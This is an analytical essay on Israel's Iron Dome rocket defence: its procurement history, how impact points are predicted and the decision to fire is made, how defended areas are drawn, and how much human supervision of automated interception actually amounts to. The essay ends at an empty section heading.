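The time available to intercept a rocket depends heavily on how far away it is launched. Without drag, a Qassam with a 10 km range would launch at about 313 m/s. Fired almost flat, it would take about 3 seconds to travel 1 km, 6 seconds for 2 km and 13 seconds for 4 km. Everything from detection to interception has to happen within that time, so the defence has almost no chance at 1 or 2 km.

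The reply was that rocket crews seldom fire from the border fence, where Israeli troops can see them. They prefer cover among buildings further back, and each extra kilometre gives the defence more time. A steeply fired Qassam would also stay in the air for about a minute, again ignoring drag. The Nagel committee counted Iron Dome among the systems relevant to protecting Sderot and Ashkelon, a larger city up the coast.

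The contract shows that the ministry knew of a gap. The air force had asked for a system that could intercept rockets fired from short, medium and long ranges. For some of these ranges, the April 2007 agreement accepted "reduced" performance, meaning whatever development produced, without binding Rafael to any level. The published audit does not name the ranges, but Iron Dome's quoted lower limit of 4 km suggests that they included the shortest.

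Here the laser had an advantage, because its beam reaches the target almost instantly. It would still have needed a clear sky and time to track the rocket and heat it for a couple of seconds. Iron Dome later shot down rockets aimed at Sderot, so the critics were wrong about the town as a whole, though they were largely right about rockets fired from the nearest launch sites.

### Development before approval

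Peretz chose Iron Dome on 1 February 2007, although the army's deputy chief of staff and its head of planning advised him to wait until April or May, when they would have a fuller analysis. He answered that a defence against short-range rockets was essential and that Iron Dome needed money from outside the defence budget. The prime minister, Ehud Olmert, agreed three days later.

The State Comptroller's dates show how far the work had already gone:

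| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 3 August 2005 | Gold decides on the programme, including full development and purchase |
| February 2006 | Army analysts recommend stopping the demonstration or reviewing it properly |
| 12 November 2006 | Weapons administration tells Rafael to begin full development |
| 15 November 2006 | Air force approves a statement that it needs such a system |
| 19 November 2006 | Keren appoints the Nagel committee |
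| 1 February 2007 | Peretz chooses Iron Dome |
| April 2007 | Ministry signs the contract with Rafael |
| 23 December 2007 | Committee of ministers approves the project |

The ministry's rules required the chief of staff, the defence minister and the government to approve full development of such a large project. The State Comptroller concluded that Gold had made a decision that belonged to them. The administration disputed this, saying that the 2005 decision had set a direction and that no written order to Rafael existed for November 2006. The auditors relied on Rafael's own presentation and an internal draft, both of which gave 12 November as the start date.

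As late as July 2008, the air force had not written the detailed requirement that should have guided Iron Dome's design. The defense ministry's cost estimate rose by about 40 percent in eight months. Nobody in the army had worked out how much protection the planned number of batteries would give, or compared it with the protection from more shelters and more strikes on launchers.

The Jerusalem Post's *Anti missile system not thought out* reported in March 2009 that the ministry took the report as "a badge of honor" and blamed the shortcomings on its ambition to field a working system quickly. Army officials told Israel National News much the same. Gold said in his defence that he had merged basic research with early development, which he called "a gray area" and considered within his authority.

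On the evidence of early 2007, preferring a missile to a laser was sound. The laser was known to struggle with cloud and volleys, the United States had stopped paying for it, and there was little evidence for Skyguard beyond its maker's claims. The National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, reviewed the choice that April and found that Skyguard's only advantage was its earlier due date, and that lead was shrinking. The Nagel committee's support counts for less than it seems to, because Keren appointed the committee a week after his administration had apparently told Rafael to go ahead. Building any interceptor at all was still risky, since Iron Dome had not yet intercepted anything and the army had not done the analysis that might have justified the decision.

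### Tests and the first battery

Rafael flew the Tamir successfully in July 2008. In July 2009 the system intercepted its first targets, rockets that imitated Qassams and short Katyushas, and in January 2010 it stopped several volleys. These tests showed that the design worked, but not how often it would work in war, because on a test range the launch points are known and the crews are prepared.

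American doubts about the system eased after a US team assessed it in September 2009, and in May 2010 President Barack Obama's administration asked Congress for $205 million to buy more batteries.

Peretz had expected the first battery about two and a half years after the contract was signed, around October 2009, but the air force needed more time to train crews. It deployed the first battery near the southern city of Beersheba on 27 March 2011, almost four years after the signing. On 7 April, a battery near Ashkelon shot down a rocket from Gaza, Iron Dome's first interception in combat.

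## Predicting where a rocket will land and deciding whether to fire

Before the battery near Ashkelon could fire on 7 April 2011, its computer had to predict where the rocket would land, and someone had to have marked that place as worth defending. The prediction can be wrong. People decide which places to defend as a matter of policy, long before a rocket is launched.

Selective engagement means firing only at projectiles whose predicted impact point lies in such a marked zone, or defended area. The decision depends on what the rocket threatens, not just on how precisely the computer can predict where it will land. A rocket predicted to land within 10 m of a point in the middle of a wheat field doesn't justify a missile, but another may justify two even if the computer can only predict that it will fall within half a kilometre of a school.

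Israel keeps Iron Dome's algorithm secret, and public descriptions, such as the reference page *Iron Dome (Israel)* by the Washington think tank CSIS, give only an outline. According to Army Technology, the system let rockets heading for open fields pass in its final tests in July 2010. The estimation methods below come from open research on similar projectiles, and the firing rule is the standard way to reason about whether to fire. Iron Dome probably uses similar estimation methods, since its designers faced the same physics, but it is less certain that it uses this firing rule.

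### From radar echoes to a patch of ground

A radar measures a target's distance, its compass direction and its angle above the horizon, each with a small error. In *Impact Point Prediction for Thrusting Projectiles in the Presence of Wind* (2012), Bar-Shalom, Willett and colleagues simulated a radar that takes ten measurements a second, with a typical error of 10 m in distance and 5 milliradians in each angle. At 5 km, an angular error of 5 milliradians shifts the measured position by 25 m.

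Predicting the impact point requires the rocket's position and velocity, but a single measurement gives only position. Two measurements a tenth of a second apart give a velocity, but if each is 25 m off, that velocity is wrong by about 350 m/s, which is close to the speed of the rocket. The computer therefore has to combine a long series of measurements, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the current estimate, compares the prediction with the next measurement, and shifts the estimate part of the way towards that measurement. The more reliable the measurement is compared with the estimate, the larger the shift.

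If gravity were the only force on the rocket, the error in its estimated velocity would fall quickly as tracking continued. With N measurements over T seconds, each with an error of σ metres, the velocity error is about σ√(12/N)/T. For 25 m errors and ten measurements a second, that is 27 m/s after one second, 3.4 m/s after four and 0.9 m/s after ten. The error in the predicted impact point is the velocity error multiplied by the remaining flight time, and both shrink as tracking continues. For the 20 km rocket, which flies for 64 seconds, the error on the ground is about 1,700 m after one second of tracking, 200 m after four and 50 m after ten.

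The drag-free range formula, R = v² sin(2θ)/g, gives the same result. Each 1 m/s change in launch speed changes the range by about 2R/v, which for the 20 km rocket is 2 × 20,000 / 443, or 90 m. Halfway through the flight, a 1 m/s error in forward speed moves the impact point by only 32 m, and with ten seconds left, by 10 m.

An error in the launch angle matters much less in this case. Range is at its maximum at 45 degrees, so a slightly steeper or flatter launch barely changes it, and a one-degree error moves the predicted impact point by 12 m. At the same speed and a launch angle of 30 degrees, a one-degree error moves it by about 350 m. A one-degree error in compass direction moves the prediction 350 m to the side at a range of 20 km, whatever the launch angle.

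### Drag, thrust and wind

Air resistance slows a projectile in proportion to the air's density, the square of the projectile's speed, and a factor that depends on its shape, width and weight. The 120 mm round in the simulation reached 315 m/s and landed about 7.2 km away, but without drag that speed would have carried it about 10 km. A 10% error in the computer's drag figure would shift the predicted impact point by 200 m or more.

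A defender can't look up a rocket's drag, because the radar doesn't identify the type of rocket, and two home-made rockets of the same type may differ. The computer has to estimate drag from how fast the projectile slows down. This is very difficult while the motor burns, because thrust and drag act in opposite directions along the line of flight and the radar can measure only their net effect. Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran several filters at once, each with one model for powered flight and one for free flight, and each starting from a different guess at the drag. The computer then kept the filter whose predictions had best matched the measurements.

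Predicting where a rocket will land is almost useless while its motor is still burning. Suppose a motor takes two seconds to bring a rocket with a 20 km range to 443 m/s. A fifth of a second before burnout, the rocket is moving at about 399 m/s, and a computer that assumed the motor had just stopped would predict a landing 16 km from the launcher, nearly 4 km short.

After burnout, the computer calculates the projectile's motion in small time steps, updating drag and gravity at each one, until the predicted path reaches the ground. It carries the uncertainty forward in the same way. This produces an ellipse on the ground, usually longest along the line of flight, that should contain the impact point with a stated probability such as 99 percent. The table gives the typical (root mean square) errors from the simulation for the 120 mm round, which flew for 41 seconds. The better radar had errors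 of 5 m and 3 milliradians.

| Time tracked | Flight time left | Error, ordinary radar | Error, better radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 s | 35 s | 748 m | 507 m |
| 8 s | 33 s | 523 m | 491 m |
| 12 s | 29 s | 309 m | 195 m |
| 16 s | 25 s | 131 m | 71 m |
| 20.5 s | 20.5 s | 49 m | 35 m |

The gravity-only formula greatly underestimates the early errors. It gives about 65 m after six seconds, compared with 748 m in the simulation, and most of the gap arises because the drag and thrust are unknown. Wind matters less: when the filter ignored a 10 m/s crosswind, the halfway error for a 60 mm round rose from 43 to 59 m, and giving the filter the correct wind removed the increase.

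Real radars would probably predict impact points less accurately than the table shows, because the simulation had no missed or false detections, a constant wind, and a radar only about a kilometre from the point of impact. Early in the flight, many of the simulated impact points also fell outside the ellipses meant to contain them. An ellipse computed after six seconds therefore understates the uncertainty, and a decision to fire or hold based on it would assume the prediction is more accurate than it is.

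The paper sets the maximum acceptable error at 10 percent of the range, or about 700 m for this round. That may be accurate enough for warning a base, but it is too coarse to predict whether a rocket will land in a suburb or in the field beside it.

Hilla Haddad Chmelnik, who worked on Iron Dome's development, described the same narrowing for public alerts about Iranian ballistic missiles in a March 2026 Globes interview, *Interception is not 100% but percentages are very high*. She said the warning covers a wide polygon early in the flight, and as the missile approaches, the computers can refine it and sound the sirens only where they are needed.

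### When a rocket is worth an interceptor

The defence should fire if p × L is greater than V, where p is the probability that the rocket lands in a defended area, L is the expected loss if it does, and V is the value of the interceptors needed to stop it. An interceptor saves L only when it hits, so p × L should strictly be multiplied by the chance of a hit, but this changes little if the interceptor is reliable.

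Suppose a rocket landing in a suburb does $2 million of harm on average, counting deaths and injuries as well as damage, and the interceptors are worth $100,000. Both figures are invented for illustration. The defence should then fire whenever p, the probability that the rocket will land in the suburb, is above 5 percent. With such a low threshold, it will rightly shoot at many rockets that would probably have missed the suburb.

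V is more than the purchase price because an interceptor fired now can't be used against a later rocket, so its value rises as the stock runs down. Haddad Chmelnik told Globes that interceptors are "by definition scarce" and that the air force manages their use carefully. If scarcity makes them four times as valuable, the threshold in the example rises to 20 percent, and a rocket that was worth intercepting earlier in the day may no longer be.

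Iron Dome may use a simpler rule. Public accounts describe a yes-or-no test of whether the predicted impact point lies in a defended area. This test can approximate the full rule if planners draw each boundary some distance outside the last houses. There is no public information on how wide any such margin is or whether it changes during a war.

*A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) describes a more elaborate method, which ranks incoming threats by their apparent intent, capability and closeness, deals with the highest-ranked first, and matches each to a weapon with a high enough chance of destroying it. The method assumes each threat will keep its current velocity, which suits an aircraft better than a falling rocket. Nothing connects it with Iron Dome.

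### What waiting buys and what it costs

Suppose the same 120 mm round is predicted to land in a field 200 m short of a suburb. For simplicity, this example assumes that the predicted impact point stays fixed as the error shrinks, and that the error along the line of flight is normally distributed. With the ordinary radar's errors, the chance that the round reaches the suburb is 39 percent after six seconds of tracking, 26 percent after twelve, 6 percent after sixteen, and almost zero at the halfway point.

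With a firing threshold of a 5 percent chance that the rocket will land in the suburb, a defence that decides within sixteen seconds fires, while one that waits until twenty seconds does not and saves its interceptors. Predicting which side of a border between field and suburb a rocket will land on is therefore mainly a problem of time, because with enough tracking the answer becomes clear for nearly every rocket.

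The interceptor also needs time to reach the rocket. Assume that a Tamir takes ten seconds to get there and should intercept at least five seconds before impact, while the rocket is still well above the houses. The defence must then launch with at least fifteen seconds left. The 120 mm round has 20.5 seconds left at the halfway point, so the defence can wait until then and still have about five seconds to spare.

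But waiting can leave no time for a second attempt. The first interceptor takes ten seconds, checking whether it hit takes a second or two, and the second interceptor takes another ten. With the five-second margin, the first interceptor would have to launch when the round has about 27 seconds of flight remaining. At that moment the ordinary radar's error is still over 200 m, so the defence can't yet predict whether the round will reach the suburb.

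A rocket fired on a flat trajectory from 4 km away lands after nine seconds, so the defence must fire on its first usable track or not at all. If the rules require a person to approve the interception, they must do so within the same few seconds.

*Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), a study of interceptors in orbit, describes the same trade-off on a larger scale. In its example, the defence could fire 45 seconds after an enemy missile's launch, but it would have no time for a decision and might waste an interceptor on a missile that posed no serious threat. It would also be very uncertain where the interceptor and missile will meet. Waiting 30 seconds gives a better track, but a solid-fuel missile is by then 40 percent of the way through its burn. The analogy is loose, because a missile under power is much harder to predict than a coasting rocket, and a Tamir can correct part of an early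 error with its fins.

### Why fire two

Let k be the probability that one interceptor destroys its target, known as the single-shot kill probability. If the defence fires two interceptors and their results are independent, both miss with probability (1−k)². For k = 0.8, the share of rockets that get through drops from 20 percent with one interceptor to 4 percent with two. According to press accounts, Iron Dome usually fired two interceptors at each rocket in the 2011 fighting.

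Two interceptors fired at one rocket probably don't miss independently. Both chase the same target and fly towards a meeting point calculated from the same radar track, so whatever makes one miss may make the other miss too. After the fighting of October 2011, an Israeli army inquiry found that a radar failure had caused some interceptors to miss.

Suppose a shared fault makes every interceptor miss in one engagement out of ten, and in the other nine each interceptor independently hits 89 percent of the time. A single interceptor then succeeds 80 percent of the time overall. Two interceptors both miss in 11 percent of engagements, nearly three times the 4 percent expected if all their misses were independent, and a third interceptor would hardly help.

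Shared faults also make it hard to estimate k, the chance that a single interceptor succeeds, from overall results. Figures that circulated in late 2011 put Iron Dome's success rate at about 75 percent when it fired. If crews fired two interceptors each time and the misses were independent, k was 0.5, because 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. If every miss came from a fault shared by both interceptors, k was 0.75 and the second interceptor added nothing. The true value of k was presumably between the two.

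Firing one interceptor, then a second only if the first misses, gives the same 4 percent leakage at k = 0.8 as firing two at once, but uses 1.2 interceptors on average instead of two. It also gives the radar time to improve the track before the second shot, which may correct a fault that would have made both interceptors miss. But it takes longer, and most short-range rockets don't fly long enough to allow it.

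When several rockets arrive together, the defence also has to divide its interceptors among them. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that if all the interceptors are fired in one salvo at identical targets, spreading them as evenly as possible leaves the fewest targets on average. With ten rockets, twenty interceptors and k = 0.8, assigning two interceptors to each rocket lets an average of 0.4 rockets through. Assigning each interceptor to a random rocket would let through about 1.9, because some rockets would get four interceptors and others none. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) finds that even spreading is also the best policy for a defence that fires in rounds and observes the results of each before the next, if the threats are equally hard to stop.

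Rockets that are equally hard to hit may be heading for very different places, so neither result replaces the firing rule. Spreading interceptors evenly over ten rockets makes no sense if six of them will land in the sea.

### Two ways to be wrong

The defence can misclassify a rocket in two ways. It can treat a harmless rocket as threatening and waste interceptors on it, or treat a threatening rocket as harmless and let it land without trying to stop it. With a lower firing threshold, fewer threatening rockets land unopposed, but the defence wastes more interceptors.

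Suppose 100 rockets come in and 25 are heading for defended areas, close to the share that fell in built-up areas in northern Israel in 2006. If the computer misclassifies a tenth of the 75 harmless rockets as threats, the defence uses about 15 extra interceptors, at two per rocket. If it misclassifies one of the 25 threatening rockets as harmless, that rocket gets through. The defence fires two interceptors at each of the other 24, and if 4 percent of those rockets still get past, about one more gets through. The single misclassified rocket therefore doubles the number of hits, and a better interceptor would not prevent this because none is fired at that rocket. *Modeling short-range ballistic missile defense and Israel's Iron Dome system* (Armstrong, 2014) includes imperfect classification among the extensions to its mathematical model for this kind of reason.

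A rocket that breaks up in flight can cause both errors. Suppose the 20 km rocket comes apart at the top of its path, 5 km up and 10 km short of its target. The heavy warhead keeps most of its speed and lands near the original impact point, while a torn piece of casing quickly loses its forward speed and may fall almost straight down, kilometres short. The radar now detects several objects instead of one, and the filter's estimate of drag, built up over half the flight, is wrong for all of them. The computer has to start new tracks with half the time gone. The sensible policy is to fire at the piece carrying the explosive, but a radar track alone may not show which piece that is. Haddad Chmelnik described a deliberate version of this problem in Iran's cluster missiles, which scatter their load over a wide area rather than landing at a single impact point.

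On 18 August 2011, Palestinian groups in Gaza fired four rockets at Ashkelon. Ynetnews' *Iron Dome intercepts 2 rockets fired at Israel* (2011), published that evening, reported that the system intercepted two and that the other two exploded in open spaces without causing injuries or damage. Later accounts explain that the system had classed those two as harmless and ignored them. At two interceptors per rocket, this selective engagement would have saved four of the eight interceptors needed to engage all the rockets.

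The evidence supports only half of this. The defence was right to leave alone the two rockets that fell in the open, if that was a choice, which the report from the day doesn't state. Nobody can know whether the other two would have hit Ashkelon, because a destroyed rocket has no impact point to compare with the forecast. Outsiders who count craters can therefore find threatening rockets that the defence ignored, but not harmless ones that it shot down, which look like successes. The Israeli military could estimate how many harmless rockets it shot down from its stored radar tracks, but only by using the same sort of calculation that might have been wrong in the first place.

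### Who draws the defended areas

To defend a country, someone has to go over the map and decide which places to protect. This decision hardly comes up on an American base, where the area worth defending is roughly the ground inside the fence.

In Israel the Defence Ministry and the army hold this authority. The exact procedure isn't public, but correspondence over the Bedouin villages of the Negev, Israel's southern desert, shows who is responsible for the result. About 80,000 people live there in 35 villages that the state doesn't recognise, many in shacks of corrugated metal. *Lack of protection against missiles and rockets in the unrecognized villages* (2023), a position paper by the Negev Coexistence Forum, which campaigns for the residents, reports that the authorities used to define these villages officially as "open space" and that Iron Dome did not fully shield them. *Ensure Protection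 of the Unrecognized Villages in the Negev* (2022), by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, gives the same explanation for several missiles that landed in the villages without being intercepted.

A rocket killed a Bedouin man, Auda al-Wadj, near the town of Dimona in the summer of 2014. *Israel's Iron Dome doesn't cover Bedouins*, published by The Electronic Intifada, an outlet that campaigns for the Palestinian cause, quotes Yitzhak Aharonovich, then public security minister, as saying that Iron Dome "does not protect agricultural areas". These accounts come from critics of the policy, but the minister's remark, if accurate, confirms their main point.

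In May 2021 several organisations asked the defence minister, Benny Gantz, and the army's Home Front Command to define unrecognised villages as populated areas in the Iron Dome system. That June, in reply to a question from a member of parliament, Gantz said that Iron Dome covers every "continuous cluster of buildings", including clusters in these villages. This is the closest thing to a public definition of a defended area. It sets no minimum number of buildings or maximum distance between them, so a family's shacks on a hillside a kilometre from the next family's might not qualify.

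The Negev Coexistence Forum counted seven Bedouin residents, six of them children, killed by rockets in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. These deaths don't show that the map was still at fault. Officials maintained by then that the whole region was inside the protected area, and the Forum's paper deals mainly with missing shelters and sirens. Rockets can also get through when interceptors miss or when too many rockets arrive at once.

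Israeli courts have been reluctant to second-guess such choices. In August 2011 the High Court rejected a petition to make the government deploy Iron Dome in communities on the Gaza border. A case that began in 2014 concerned portable shelters for the Bedouin villages, not the interception map. The court held that the state must protect its residents but that the authorities may choose how. It reasoned that covering one area would expose another.

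In the firing rule, the expected loss L depends on how many people are under the rocket and how well they are protected, so the authorities ought to weigh both. A rocket that lands among metal shacks with no shelter or siren will probably kill more people than one that lands among the same number of people in reinforced rooms. On that reasoning, an unsheltered village should have a lower threshold for firing than a sheltered suburb of the same size, whatever the village's legal status.

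## Human supervision when there are seconds to decide

Once the computer predicts that a rocket will land in a defended area, the soldiers on duty either order the system to fire or watch it fire automatically.

Military writers describe the crew's role by its place in a "loop" that runs from detecting a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon picks and attacks targets with nobody involved.

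The difference between a human in the loop, who must approve each shot, and a human on the loop, who can only veto it, is clearest when the operator does nothing. If a rocket is heading for a school and the operator freezes, a weapon that needs approval lets the rocket land, while one that fires unless vetoed may save the school. But if the computer has mistaken a helicopter for a rocket, requiring approval saves the helicopter, which the other weapon may destroy.

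*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems by two international relations scholars, uses a finer, five-level scale based on the work of the robotics professor Noel Sharkey. Its labels differ from the usual ones only at the level that matters most here.

| What the person does | Label on the five-level scale | Usual label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberates about a specific target, then attacks | In the loop | In the loop |
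| Chooses from targets that a program suggests | In the loop | In the loop |
| Approves a target that a program has selected | On the loop | In the loop |
| Has a limited time to veto the attack | On the loop | On the loop |
| Nothing | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |

Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed there is little difference between requiring a person to approve the computer's choice and allowing a person to veto it, because the person has no time to think in either case. They still use the usual label elsewhere, when they describe how an air defence system fires. Two writers can therefore agree on everything an Iron Dome crew does and still disagree about whether it is in the loop.

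### Two approvals for one gun

At an American base in Iraq, soldiers and sailors both had to agree before the C-RAM gun fired. *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009) follows the first class of sailors through a ten-week Army course on the gun. Soldiers watched the airspace over the base from a control room called the engagement operations cell, and sailors operated the guns.

The gun's radar locked on to a round once it entered the zone where the gun was allowed to fire. The cell then gave the gun crew approval to engage. The gun aimed itself, but before firing, its operator made a last check that the target wasn't a Coalition aircraft. The "permit to fire" that passes between the command system and the gun is the electronic part of this procedure, and the no-engage sectors narrow the crew's task further.

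People are in the loop twice, but both checks are mainly about aircraft, and nobody in the cell or at the gun estimates the shell's path.

Lord Astor of Hever told Parliament in 2014 that a few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, can acquire their own targets, but that a person must still authorise the shot. British military doctrine from 2017 says that the Phalanx in automatic mode can destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". Both statements, which Bode and Watts quote, can be true, because the minister was describing how British forces used the weapon and the doctrine covers what it can do.

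The same distinction applies to the American guns. They have an automatic mode, but armies keep their rules of engagement secret and change them as a conflict changes. Bode and Watts acknowledge that a weapon with automatic functions may not be used that way. Brabenec describes a training course held four years after the gun reached Iraq, which is good evidence of the normal procedure but little evidence of what a commander might allow during a heavy attack.

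### Inside the Iron Dome cabin

An Iron Dome crew works in a trailer near the launchers. According to *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’*, Ynet's interview with a crew after Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, a shift usually has five soldiers and lasts about three and a half hours. The crew includes a commanding officer, several "interceptors" who operate the system, and a technician who keeps it running. Most are in their early twenties.

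Published accounts disagree about what these five people do when a rocket appears. *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, from the trade site Defense Update, describes the control software, apparently during testing. Mosaic's *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018) covers the system's development. Serving soldiers describe the work in Ynet's *Trigger fingers* (April 2017), The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South* (early 2024) and an interview with Israel Today.

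| Account | Who describes it | What starts a launch | Time to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Update | Trade press | The operator approves the plan that the computer recommends | Not stated |
| Mosaic | History of the project | An automated system chooses while five soldiers monitor it | Under 15 seconds, too short to press a button |
| Ynet | Lt. Dima Kisilov, who commanded a shift near Eilat | The officer judges the data and orders the launch | 15 seconds at most, usually less |
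| The Jerusalem Post | Lt. "O", responsible for the Haifa area | The officer on shift approves | Sometimes 3 to 5 seconds |
| Israel Today | "Elisha", an operator | A soldier decides and presses the firing switch | "In a flash" |

According to Defense Update, the software marks a rocket in red if it threatens a protected area, then works through more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds. It compares launchers and interception points, rules out options that would endanger friendly aircraft or violate a no-fire zone, and displays the best one. The operator can approve that plan, pick another from the list or order a particular launcher to fire. The missile launches as soon as the operator approves.

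Kisilov said there is "no such thing as auto-pilot" and described an interception from February 2017. Late one evening, four targets appeared on his screen, heading from Egypt's Sinai peninsula towards the resort city of Eilat. He had to decide whether they were rockets, since the radar also picks up birds and clouds, and whether they threatened Israel or belonged to the fighting inside Sinai. He asked the technician, whose screen showed slightly different data, and then ordered the interception. The event took 14 seconds.

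That contradicts Mosaic's statement that the designers had written people out of the decision. The soldiers are the better witnesses to ordinary practice, because they did the job and their accounts agree over several years. Their evidence isn't neutral, though, because they were serving in an army that has reason to present its crews as decisive. Mosaic's statement comes from a passage about the system's development and describes what it was going to do. The designers may well have built an automatic mode that crews seldom use. Bode and Watts say that air defence systems generally have both a manual mode, in which the operator authorises the launch, and an automatic one. None of these soldiers describes switching Iron Dome to automatic, but that doesn't rule out crews doing so during a large barrage.

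One approval might also cover more than one missile. Lt. O said that he decides "for the defense group" and gives its soldiers approval to fire. Lapidot (2016) asked how much leeway operators have and was told that the commander of the interception centre has full discretion within the policy for the area he protects, and that he intercepts any target that meets the criteria. This discretion is limited, since the officer applies a rule that someone else wrote and uses his own judgement to decide whether the object on the screen fits it.

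### Where the seconds go

The Qassam from the earlier discussion of Sderot, modelled without drag and with a 10 km range, flies for 28.5 seconds when fired on the lower of its two possible paths at a town 8 km away. The table divides up that time. All the allowances are assumptions, since Israel publishes none of them. The ten seconds for the Tamir's flight and the five-second margin come from the earlier discussion of when to fire.

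| Seconds after launch | What happens | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | The rocket's motor burns and the radar detects it | 2 s |
| 2–7 | The radar tracks it and the computer narrows down the impact point | 5 s |
| 7–9 | The computer compares possible interceptions and displays a plan | 2 s |
| 9–13.5 | The officer decides | 4.5 s |
| 13.5–23.5 | The Tamir flies to the meeting point | 10 s |
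| 23.5–28.5 | Margin that keeps the explosion well above the houses | 5 s |

Noticing a new symbol and pressing a button takes perhaps a second, so the officer has three or four seconds for judgement. That is close to Lt. O's three to five seconds, although different assumptions would have given a different answer. But the officer can start studying the track at detection, which gives him about 11 seconds to decide whether it looks like a rocket. The computer has a usable impact point and a plan only for the last few of those seconds.

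A small reduction in distance leaves the officer much less time to decide. At its full range of 10 km the same rocket flies for 45 seconds, and the officer has 21 seconds. From 6 km it flies for 20 seconds, and the Tamir would have to launch before the computer had displayed a plan. The officer could still have about three seconds if the Tamir needed only five seconds to reach a closer meeting point and the margin were cut to three seconds. From 4 km the rocket flies for 13 seconds, and even those allowances leave no time for a person to decide. At that distance the crew can only authorise fire in advance or accept that some rockets will land.

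The gun's crew sometimes has longer to decide. In the earlier example, the mortar shell fired steeply from 3 km away takes 28 seconds to come within the gun's reach, so the cell can clear the airspace and give its approval without delaying the shot. The fast rocket fired almost flat from 4 km leaves three seconds or less before the gun must open fire, and two approvals would use up most of that time.

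A slow target leaves enough time for human supervision. Lt. O described a case in which he had time to get a more senior officer's permission before his crew shot down a drone.

### Is the approval a real decision?

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defence systems has become "meaningless" in some specific decisions. People still sit at the console, but speed and complexity keep them from deliberating, and each upgrade has left them with less to do. Some of the argument's premises apply better than others to weapons that shoot down rockets.

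The time budget supports the premise that crews have too little time, at least for short flights. The study's own measure, response time, is weaker evidence. The reported figure is about six seconds for several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir, and the study raises the question of whether anyone could deliberate in that time. But response time is how fast a system can go from detection to firing in automatic mode. If the rocket is far enough away, the crew of a system that can respond in six seconds still has 20 seconds.

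More time doesn't guarantee a better decision either. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and the crew of the American cruiser that destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988 decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Both had much longer than an Iron Dome officer has.

A second premise is that the operator has no independent information. An operator who relies on the same radar as the computer can't catch a radar error. An Iron Dome officer can compare the technician's data with his own, as Kisilov did, but both come from the same battery. He also can't recalculate an impact point in his head, so his approval adds almost nothing to the computer's prediction of where the rocket will land. But he can help identify the object, because he knows whether there is fighting across the border, what orders he has and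 how a flock of birds moves on the screen.

C-RAM does better here. The cell has an air picture from several radars, the gun has an infrared camera, and the people watching them sit in different places. Bode and Watts quote the manufacturer of the French Crotale missile system, which argues that a radar shows that something is there, while a camera can show whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. At a C-RAM gun, the camera's benefit depends on visibility and on the operator having a second or two to look.

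People who work with a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Bode and Watts draw mainly on the Patriot, whose crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, while the US Army cut their training because it was so confident in the automatic mode. Iron Dome crews get far more practice with real targets, but that practice may encourage the same habit. If one in 500 of the computer's proposals is a mistake, an operator who approves everything without looking will be right 99.8 percent of the time, and his record will look just like a careful colleague's until a mistake comes up. The high success rates that officers quote therefore don't show whether operators check the proposals before approving them.

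Many simultaneous targets are the hardest problem for human supervision. Uzi Rubin told Reuters' *Israel’s Iron Dome* that a launcher can fire all 20 of its interceptors in about ten seconds, or one every half-second. No officer can make a separate judgement at that rate. If 20 rockets arrive together and the officer has 4.5 seconds, he has less than a quarter of a second for each.

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Lt. "N", an officer near the Gaza border, took command of her battery during the attack and was relieved at 10:30. By The Jerusalem Post's account, Hamas fired about 3,000 rockets in those four hours, an average of one every 4.8 seconds, though several batteries shared the work and many rockets were heading for open ground. "It is all automatic in your head," she said. Her description fits someone following a drill, which is probably the best anyone can do under such an attack.

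Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control: the operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The operator must also be able to stop the attack. By these tests, an Iron Dome officer facing a single rocket fired from 8 km away seems to have real but limited control, mostly over the identity of the target. The same officer facing a dense volley controls whether the battery fires at all, but has very little control over individual shots.

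### Decisions made before the launch

Defenders of these systems answer that people exercise most of their control earlier. Someone decides where the battery stands, which areas it defends, what counts as a threatening rocket, which sectors of sky it must not fire into, and when a crew may use an automatic mode. Kisilov said that he acted on existing orders and his training, and Lapidot describes the same arrangement in his interview.

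A 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes three ways to control such weapons. People can build in limits, such as the types of target a weapon may attack, restrict where and for how long it is used, and supervise it. Bode and Watts accept that all three are useful but insist that supervision at the moment of firing is the decisive one, because settings made in advance can behave in unexpected ways and only someone on the spot can notice.

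Defenders of automated interception have a much better case than its critics when the targets are unguided rockets. An unguided rocket follows a predictable path and has no crew, and nobody fires one at a city by accident. Once an officer knows that the object is a rocket and where it will land, he has little left to decide. A commander who has thought calmly about the firing rule for a week will probably decide better than a lieutenant with four seconds.

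Decisions made in advance fail when the object isn't what the rules assumed. Bode and Watts have their strongest evidence on this problem of identification, since all five shootdowns they examine involved aircraft. None involved Iron Dome or a C-RAM gun, and the systems involved were designed to shoot down aircraft as well as missiles. The cases show what can go wrong when crews trust or misread a system, but not how often it would go wrong with a weapon that searches for small objects on ballistic paths. They also suggest that the operator's few seconds are better spent asking whether the target is really a rocket than checking the computer's arithmetic, which is how the C-RAM procedure already uses them.

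Bode and Watts also object that formal approval puts the responsibility for a bad shot on the most junior person in the chain, even if the fault lay in the settings or the software. They describe these operators as unintentionally "set up to fail". The defenders' answer doesn't address this objection. If the important decisions come earlier, the people who made them should share responsibility for the result.

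### Why the rules are lenient

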